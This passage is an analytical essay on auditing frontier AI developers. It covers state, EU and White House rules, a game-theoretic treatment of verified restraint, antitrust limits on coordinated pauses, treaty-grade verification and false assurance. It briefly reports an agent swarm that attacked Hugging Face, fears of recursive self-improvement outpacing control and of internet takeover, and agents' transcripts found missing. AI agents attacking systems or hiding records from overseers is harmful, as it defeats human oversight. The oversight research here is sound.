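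The developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must address, but it mostly requires the developer to describe its approach and doesn't specify how good the approach must be. A developer could set a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, follow its framework exactly and pass the audit. Brundage and colleagues gave this as their reason for asking auditors to apply outside standards as well as check a company's own claims.

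The law gives auditors more access than most voluntary arrangements do. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or make the fee depend on the result. But it still chooses the auditor, so the auditor still risks losing next year's contract if its findings are unfavorable.

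Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The company may also redact the report when officials ask for access to it, so officials may have to decide whether a fault deserves a fine without reading the passage that describes it. However, another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to obtain some.

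The audit section doesn't require the company to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But a company that departs from its framework is breaking the law, so an auditor who reports the departure gives the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Even if detection were certain, a single $3 million fine wouldn't make the $20 million safeguard in the earlier deterrence example worth buying. Publication may matter more, since investors, staff and journalists can read that the auditor found a violation.

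Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. People harmed by a model can't sue under the Act, so enforcement depends heavily on how much effort that office puts into reading the reports.

The Act also lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, if the state agency designates them as equivalent. The federal rules would have to require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. No federal rules in force appear to meet that standard, though the proposed FRONTIER Act might, depending on its final terms.

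### California's rules for auditors

California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 forbids unregistered people from offering or conducting certain AI audits. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not staff an audit with anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for what is being audited. Each report must give the audit's limitations and the measures needed to correct any deficiencies. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Illinois, by contrast, has an audit mandate but no registry of auditors.

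SB 813 creates a voluntary, more demanding status for auditors, called "independent verification organisation". These organisations must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks, and report every year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. Executive order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought forward some of the deadlines in both laws by about a year. The state must now publish the criteria for these organisations by May 2027.

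The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures. These included placing verifiers inside frontier companies, having them check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

Companies may still choose to have an audit because it could help them in court under SB 813. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, the fact that the company was audited under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's summary, the exact meaning of this is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

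Suppose a company faces a $50 million claim and has a 40% chance of losing. If an audit lowered that chance to 35%, it would save the company an expected $2.5 million, which might cover the audit's fee. This reward lets California encourage audits without requiring them. But if courts give a superficial audit nearly as much credit as a thorough one, companies will buy the superficial one. The phrase "not conclusive" allows a judge or jury to ask what the auditor examined. An audit may also help the person suing, because a company that ignored an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim that it was careful.

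A safe harbour would go further by protecting any audited company from certain lawsuits. It would give companies a stronger reason to get an audit, but victims could lose their case because of an auditor's mistake, and companies would have less reason to look beyond what the auditor checks. California's weaker rule avoids most of these risks.

SB 813 also directs the state to avoid making companies repeat work. An existing assessment, such as one against an international standard for managing AI, can count towards the new requirements once any requirements it doesn't cover have been identified. This should save money, but many existing assessments cover security or management procedures and provide little evidence about whether a model would deceive its developer. Reusing them is harmless only if they are compared strictly with the new requirements.

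### New York, the European Union and the White House

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to say in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use any. A bill in the New York State Senate would also require a yearly report from an outside verifier on whether the developer follows its framework. Virginia has directed a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on some of them.

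The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and the European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Developers who sign the Code agree to let qualified independent evaluators test these models. They may skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. If they couldn't find one, they must account for the extra uncertainty in their risk assessment.

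This requirement mainly covers evaluating models, not auditing the company. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign must still satisfy the AI Act in some other way. The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers less reason to help increase the supply.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 contains more language about correcting faults than the Illinois law, but no means of enforcing it. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that any problems found are fixed.

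MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that the accord sets no consequences for breaches, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could therefore commission months of investigation and another a two-day document review, and both could say they had kept the promise.

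A board committee can be a useful recipient because it can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model on time. But its members owe their duties to the company, and the Accord doesn't give the public or the government a right to see what they receive. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

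The federal government has since created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate its policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) states that the group is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October. Until Congress or a regulator acts, only Illinois law requires American frontier developers to have an audit, and that requirement starts in 2028.

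### New York City's audits of hiring tools

No one can yet say how the Illinois mandate will work, but New York City has required AI audits since July 2023 under Local Law 144. The law applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool for race and sex bias within the year before the employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

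The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group selected most often.

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

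For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers can't be used to work out how many employers broke the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to publish, and outsiders can't tell which employers use one. If 5% of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 20 should have published an audit, and 18 reports would mean that nearly all of them complied. If half used such tools, only about 9% of those employers complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since a missing report could mean either that the employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply.

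Employers can also decide for themselves whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can argue that it does none of these things, even if the recruiters nearly always follow the score. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with auditors and others working under the law, found that lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

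Illinois has largely avoided this fault by using computing power and revenue to decide which developers it covers. Revenue is hard to dispute. Developers don't always publish how much computing power they used, but there are far fewer frontier developers than New York employers, so officials can investigate doubtful cases one by one.

The required metric also doesn't measure whether a tool chooses suitable applicants, so a tool that picks at random would have impact ratios close to 1 and pass easily. The calculation doesn't cover age or disability, and it can conceal discrimination at one employer because the rules sometimes allow auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose nine of ten equal-sized employers select 40% of both women and men, while the tenth selects 20% of women and 40% of men. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.5, but the combined ratio is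 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The law doesn't require an employer to fix or stop using a tool with a low ratio. But ordinary discrimination law still applies, and publishing a low ratio could invite a lawsuit.

Keeping quiet is cheap by comparison. The law sets penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, so a year could cost about $550,000. But for an employer that thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is about $5,500, probably less than a lawyer would charge to defend a discrimination claim.

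In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. State auditors placed test calls to the city's helpline and found that three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

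Some of those 17 employers might be exempt, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the department missed visible problems. Complaints were likely to be rare, because an applicant who never sees a notice may not know that software rejected the application. People at risk from a frontier developer's lax safeguards are even less likely to notice them before an accident, so Illinois can't rely on complaints either.

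Groves and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the law's theory of change, which relied on transparency. Nothing in the law stopped an employer from using a biased tool. For this to work, applicants would have had to find the audit, understand it and afford to look for work elsewhere. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that sold the tools, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviews reflect only the law's first months. Two researchers worked on both this study and *Null Compliance*, so the studies aren't fully independent, but the Comptroller's staff reached a similarly negative conclusion two years later using different methods.

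### Audits of large online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act corrects several of these faults. Article 37 requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each one, so a company can't exempt itself. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations at the EU's General Court and lost in 2025.

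The platform pays for the audit and must give the auditor access to data and premises. For each duty, such as handling complaints or keeping a public archive of advertisements, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the conclusion isn't positive, the auditor recommends specific changes. The platform then has one month to adopt a plan for making them or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must send the report and the plan to the Commission and publish versions of both. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

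Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits, and the platforms published the reports in late 2024. The auditors concluded that the platforms met many of their duties but found faults in particular areas. In several cases, they gave no conclusion about duties that the Commission was already investigating. Article 37 permits this if the auditor explains why.

An auditor has good reasons to stay silent about a matter under investigation. The company's lawyers may be reluctant to release evidence, and the Commission, which has stronger powers to gather information, may later reach a different conclusion. But the public then gets no audit opinion on the duties where doubts about the company are greatest. A frontier AI auditor might face the same pressure after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, when an outside opinion would be most useful.

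The Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce broad risks, such as risks to elections or to children's health, but there is no agreed measure of how much reduction is enough. An auditor can easily check that a platform wrote an assessment and considered the required subjects, but will find it much harder to judge whether the measures worked. Illinois auditors will have the same difficulty with frameworks for catastrophic risk, because it is easier to verify that a developer ran the tests it promised than that those tests would detect a dangerous model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

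In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social media platform X. The Commission faulted the design of X's blue check marks, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The audits didn't prompt the case, because the Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out.

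Audits may still have led to smaller corrections. The platforms' plans describe changes made in response to recommendations, though a company's own plan is weak evidence that the changes happened or that they wouldn't have happened anyway. The next year's auditor can check whether they were made, which is one of the better arguments for annual audits. The duty to adopt recommendations or explain a refusal would also add little burden if included in the Illinois law. Developers would still make the decision, but they would have to give reasons for refusing that regulators and the next year's auditor could examine.

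### Whether early rules build an auditing profession

Supporters of early mandates can accept most of this criticism and argue that poor audits are a step toward better ones. Accountants and engineers have had many decades to develop their methods, and AI auditors won't do the same if nobody has to hire them. Farley and Lansang expect a "virtuous cycle" in which mandates and government oversight create an industry, the public comes to value its work, and lawmakers extend the mandates.

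Illinois will test this argument, because few people are currently qualified to do the audits. The law requires an auditor who follows generally accepted auditing standards and has experience with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects these requirements to greatly restrict the choice of auditor at first, since traditional auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience.

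Malackowski and Malackowski go further, writing that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". It creates no licence for auditors and no body that could discipline a bad one. They also claim that it rules out many of the groups that test models, because these groups have research relationships with developers. That seems to overstate the restriction. The Act forbids financial interests, and a research collaboration isn't necessarily one. The Act's definitions don't settle whether free use of a developer's models counts as a financial interest.

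The two writers founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession, but their historical argument is worth considering. They describe how Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products, how the Chicago Board of Trade started grading grain, and how the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 shaped modern financial auditing. They argue that in each case someone first developed a measurement, then a profession grew up around it, and markets came to trust it.

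The securities laws are the only government mandate in this list. Insurers and merchants built the other two institutions because they were losing money without them. The proposed sequence is also a reason for caution about mandates, because AI auditors can't yet reliably measure whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability. If measurement has to come first, a mandate may produce auditors who are good at paperwork but can't detect such abilities.

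Much of the Illinois audit, however, doesn't depend on solving that problem. An auditor can already find out whether a company ran its promised tests, whether the responsible manager had the authority to stop a launch, and whether the company's public statements match its internal records. Failures in these areas can be serious, and checking for them is ordinary audit work that a competent accountant could do in 2028 with a few technical experts.

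Experience so far partly supports the defence. The Digital Services Act quickly drew large accounting firms into a new kind of work that has detailed rules about evidence and conclusions. Local Law 144 also created a market, but few reports became public and the city hardly checked them, so its auditors had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. Auditors improve when someone tells them what they got wrong, but practice alone didn't keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest.

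A mandate is therefore more likely to build a competent profession if the state repeats some of the audits, publishes the errors it finds and can exclude auditors who do bad work. California will be able to remove auditors from its registry, but it doesn't require the audits that would give them regular practice. Illinois requires audits but would have to amend its law to license auditors. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins in 2028. If some developers published their results in 2027, lawmakers would have time to correct the law before then.

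## How audits could let competing developers verify restraint

Under a law like the Illinois mandate, each developer is assessed separately, but its rivals also affect how careful it can be. A company that delays a model for six months of testing may lose its lead to one that doesn't. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front.

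In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to pause training runs for six months, and no developer did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no company could be confident the others would follow. Auditors inside every company could provide that confidence. But developers may also have had other reasons to continue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from models that weak. If most developers thought so, verification would not have led them to pause.

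### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint could mean smaller training runs, slower releases or more computing power for safety research. The table shows one developer's payoff for each combination of choices, and its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival is restrained | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is restrained | 3 | 0 |
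| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

Without audits, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both showed restraint.

Now suppose they agree to restraint, and auditors catch a developer that breaks the agreement with probability d, early enough for the rival to start racing too. A racer then gets 1 if the auditors catch it and 4 if they don't, so racing pays on average

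d × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 4 − 3d.

In this example, restraint has a payoff of 3, so both developers stay restrained as long as auditors detect at least a third of violations (d ≥ 1/3).

Late detection deters racing less. If the rival responds only after the racer has led for a share t of the period, the expected payoff from racing is 4 − 3d(1 − t), and restraint holds when d(1 − t) is at least one third.

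| Share of the period gone before the rival responds | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| One quarter | 44% |
| Half | 67% |
| Two thirds | 100% |
| More than two thirds | No audit is good enough |

Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. If an auditor reports a secret training run four months late, the developer that ran it may have gained a lead of one doubling.

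A rival may be unable to respond at all, either because it has too few chips or because the racer's AI is already improving itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. In that case, the racer gets 4 even if detection is certain.

The required chance of detection also depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is w instead of 4, restraint requires a detection chance of at least (w − 3)/(w − 1), which is 78% when w is 10. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", so a one-third chance of detection is probably too low for frontier AI.

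False alarms make restraint less attractive because they can end an agreement that everyone is keeping. If there is a 25% chance that a false alarm sets off a race, restraint is worth only 2.5 on average, and the chance of detection has to be at least 50% to deter cheating.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to control them. He also feared that a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

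By "pacing" Amodei doesn't mean stopping. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
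2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because the other steps depend on promises that someone has to check. Amodei thinks regulation would be the most effective way to pace development because it would cover companies that won't cooperate voluntarily.

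Other developers mostly welcomed the essay. Sam Altman pledged to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Rivals could easily verify this, since anyone can see what a company has released. But it wouldn't address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

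President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times as describing the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The White House Accord later that month committed six companies to outside scrutiny but not to a slower pace. The US government also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two governments deal with an accident but doesn't let either check what the other is building.

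*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that American legislation require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wrote, in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is about a third of one four-month doubling. A rival can't confirm such a delay from outside, but METR's team at Anthropic may be able to.

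Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because of AI's benefits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. His answer would show how much verification could achieve, because audits can reduce a developer's fear of its rivals but won't slow a developer that would keep going without that fear.

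### What an auditor can tell developers about each other

Apollo Research argued in 2023 that auditors could weaken a race between developers even without a formal agreement. A company's internal auditors can probably work only with its own systems, while an outside auditor may work with several companies. By sharing non-sensitive summaries, the outside auditor could show each company that the others face the same safety problems and "aren't racing ahead irresponsibly".

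Such news matters because both developers racing remains a stable outcome of the game even with audits. A developer that is sure its rival will race gets 1 by racing. By staying restrained it gets 1 only if the auditors warn it in time, and 0 otherwise, so restraint is worth d on average. Let b be the chance, in the developer's own judgement, that its rival will be restrained. Restraint then pays at least as much as racing when

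d ≥ 1/(1 + 2b).

A developer that is certain its rival will show restraint needs a detection chance of one third. The required chance rises to one half if the developer thinks the odds of restraint are even, and to two thirds if it thinks they are 25%. If its fears are exaggerated, a weaker audit is enough once an auditor corrects them.

The same mechanism can speed up a race when the fears are justified. If the chance of detection is one half, a developer will stay restrained if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to do so, but will race if an auditor's report lowers that estimate to 40%. METR's November findings on acceleration, for example, could have given Anthropic's competitors a reason to hurry, though it isn't publicly known whether any of them did.

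A rival can also be ahead because of earlier work, without breaking any agreement. The trailing developer may dislike an agreement that preserves the gap. If mutual restraint is worth only 2 to that developer, the required chance of detection rises from one third to two thirds. Auditors could avoid some of this problem by reporting whether each company kept to an agreed limit, without ranking their models.

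Apollo offered no evidence that auditors' summaries had reduced racing between developers, and current practice makes the idea hard to test. For instance, METR was reluctant to compare companies in its Frontier Risk Report, which limits what one developer can learn from it about another.

Trade secrets are a further obstacle. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A rival would need this information to judge whether Anthropic was holding back. But an auditor could confirm that no training run exceeded an agreed size without revealing how the company trained its model.

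The rival then has to trust the auditor. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR is indirectly connected to Anthropic through a funder whose co-founder now works there. Even if such a connection doesn't affect METR's findings, a competitor might hesitate to risk its business on them. Letting each developer choose one of several audit teams would help, but it would also expose the secrets to more people.

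### Competition law

An agreement to slow down may be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily skip that step and condemn the agreement if competitors have agreed to limit output. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause could look like such an agreement, because companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

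He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Arrangement | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
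| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, because a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output |

Verification can add to the antitrust risk of a joint pause. Duties to notify rivals, compliance checks and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help to prove that the companies made an agreement. A safety defence might fail, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Judges might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company that relied on this could face years of litigation and triple damages.

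Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits (*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, since Anthropic has already accepted embedded evaluators and wants governments to impose them on its competitors. The American Conservative argues that only large, established companies could easily bear the burden of regulation.

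These critics have identified a real conflict of interest. Rules that cover only the largest training runs would spare most small companies but could still protect today's leaders from a challenger trying to catch up. That is a reason for a public authority, rather than the leading companies, to set the limits.

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, obeying the law wouldn't be a conspiracy. A legal penalty could also deter racing in place of the rival's response. With only a 20% chance of detection, a penalty of 5 would reduce the average payoff from racing to 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, the same as the payoff from restraint. But American penalties would do little to restrain a developer in China.

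### What "treaty-grade" verification would demand

Two governments that distrust each other need stronger evidence than a company's customers do. Brundage and colleagues designed their highest AI Assurance Level, AAL-4, partly with an agreement between the United States and China in mind. They call its evidence "treaty-grade", meaning that it should be reliable even if a rich and determined developer tries to cheat. They think a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on an audit at the level below, AAL-3, when the stakes were very high.

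AAL-4 would require:

- *Records of all computing.* Tamper-evident logs would cover the developer's whole infrastructure, so that auditors could detect even fairly small hidden training runs and secret use of finished models.
- *Trustworthy chips.* Hardware would produce cryptographic evidence about its own state and activity, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering.
- *Inspections.* Auditors would visit buildings without warning and interview staff at short notice. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing computing power that the developer had left out of its accounts.
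- *Independent teams.* Several audit teams would work without relying on the same tools or people, and specialists would try to defeat the verification system itself.

Governments would probably have to take part to give the audits legal force and provide access to national security information. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year. That is small compared with a frontier developer's spending, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

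Auditors need permission more than new technology to make surprise visits, conduct interviews and offer rewards, but accounting for the computing is harder. A chip can already provide cryptographic evidence of which firmware it is running, but auditors would need reliable evidence of what a whole data centre did, even if its owner tried to mislead them. They would also need to know that the owner had no other data centre. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called this uncertain. Even a working system could miss a new method of evasion or an unknown weakness in its cryptography.

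Some promises are easier to verify than others. With complete records, auditors could confirm that nobody had exceeded a limit on the size of training runs. A limit on the pace of progress is harder to check, because a better algorithm can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. A promise to spend more on safety is also harder to check. Auditors can count the chips assigned to a safety team, but a developer could give that team work that mainly improves its products.

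### The missile treaty of 1987

Arms control shows that rivals can verify each other's restraint. Anthropic's example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Each country inspected the other's bases, sometimes at short notice, and stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans had to check what left the plant.

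The inspectors at Votkinsk resembled embedded evaluators in some ways, but they worked for the rival government, so neither side had to trust a third party. AI companies could hardly let a competitor's employees inspect their training code, so they need an auditor that both sides trust.

The missile ban was also easier to verify. Missiles are large, factories make them one at a time, and the treaty banned the whole class, so a single banned missile proved a violation. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Someone can also copy a finished model onto another computer. Under Amodei's plan, developers would keep training new models, so an inspector who found a training run would still have to determine whether it broke the agreed limits.

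The treaty's end shows how slow a response to an alleged violation can be. Inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019. A five-year delay might be tolerable for one type of missile, but an AI developer that raced ahead for five years while others held back could be impossible to catch up with.

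Anthropic adds that verification systems for earlier technologies, and the trust they needed, took decades to build, and that there won't be as much time for AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Both governments could then test methods such as tamper-evident logs before either had to rely on them.

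## How audits can increase risk

An audit that wrongly clears an AI system can leave people worse off than no audit, because they act on the result. Customers may buy a product they would otherwise have avoided, and the developer may stop looking for faults. Apollo Research acknowledged in 2023 that audits could do more harm than good in this way, though it expected careful communication and better tests to keep the danger small. Most of the evidence for this risk comes from older kinds of auditing.

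### False assurance

False assurance is more confidence in a system's safety than the audit's evidence justifies. Suppose 30 of every 100 AI systems are unsafe. Auditors pass every safe system and 60% of the unsafe ones, and developers withhold those that fail. Audits would then reduce the number of unsafe systems reaching the public from 30 to 18.

The audits reduce harm if people use the systems as much as they would have without audits. But if passing makes each system u times as widely used, the 18 unsafe systems that pass do as much harm as 18 × u unaudited unsafe systems. When u is above 30/18, or about 1.67, that is more harm than 30 unaudited unsafe systems would do.

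More generally, if auditors pass a share m of the unsafe systems, audits increase total harm when

u × m > 1.

The original number of unsafe systems cancels out.

| Unsafe systems that pass | Unsafe systems in use, out of 100 audited | Increase in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 5 times |
| 40% | 12 | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 18 | 1.67 times |
| 80% | 24 | 1.25 times |

One benefit Apollo expected from audits was that they could attract investment and raise public trust, so that more people would use AI. Wider use is a benefit if the audits are accurate, but inaccurate audits would also increase the use of unsafe systems.

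People may also take less care with a system that has passed an audit. For example, a hospital might stop asking doctors to check the system's output. If use rises by 30% and each use becomes 30% more harmful, total harm per unsafe system rises by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69, which is just enough to cancel the benefit in the first example.

The calculation includes only harm, not the benefits of safe systems, which would also be used more widely. Audits could therefore increase total harm and still be worthwhile overall, though this is harder to defend if the harm could be catastrophic.

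The usual proposal for preventing false assurance is for auditors to state the scope of their work and their confidence in the findings. In the example, 18 of the 88 systems that pass are unsafe, or about one in five. A buyer who knew this would be more careful than one who saw only the word "passed". But auditors seldom know how many faults they miss, so they usually can't report this figure. Nobody has measured how much passing an audit increases an AI system's use, so this route to harm is plausible but not yet observed in AI.

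### The PIP breast implants

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold silicone breast implants that the German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified. The certificate gave the implants a European mark that allowed PIP to sell them in more than 60 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. To save money, PIP secretly filled many of the implants with its own gel instead of the approved one.

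TÜV inspected the premises of the implant maker PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. France's medicines agency discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, when the implants were rupturing unusually often. PIP had by then sold almost a million defective implants worldwide, and by one estimate, there were 400,000 victims.

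TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). It later called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). PIP did make the fraud hard to detect by hiding its own gel during the annual inspections.

But TÜV's auditors could have found evidence of the fraud in PIP's purchasing records. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), a French appeal court, held that a proper check would have revealed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. This should have led to unannounced visits, which would have exposed the fraud. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that the accounts open to the auditors showed too little authorised gel to make the implants,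 and none in 2004. In a companion case, it recorded an appeal court's finding that the auditors should have noticed the problem when they visited in November 2004.

The auditors therefore had access to the evidence and only needed to compare two sets of figures. AI auditors can make similar comparisons, as METR did when it traced messages about the Hugging Face attack back to the agents' transcripts and found that most of the transcripts were missing.

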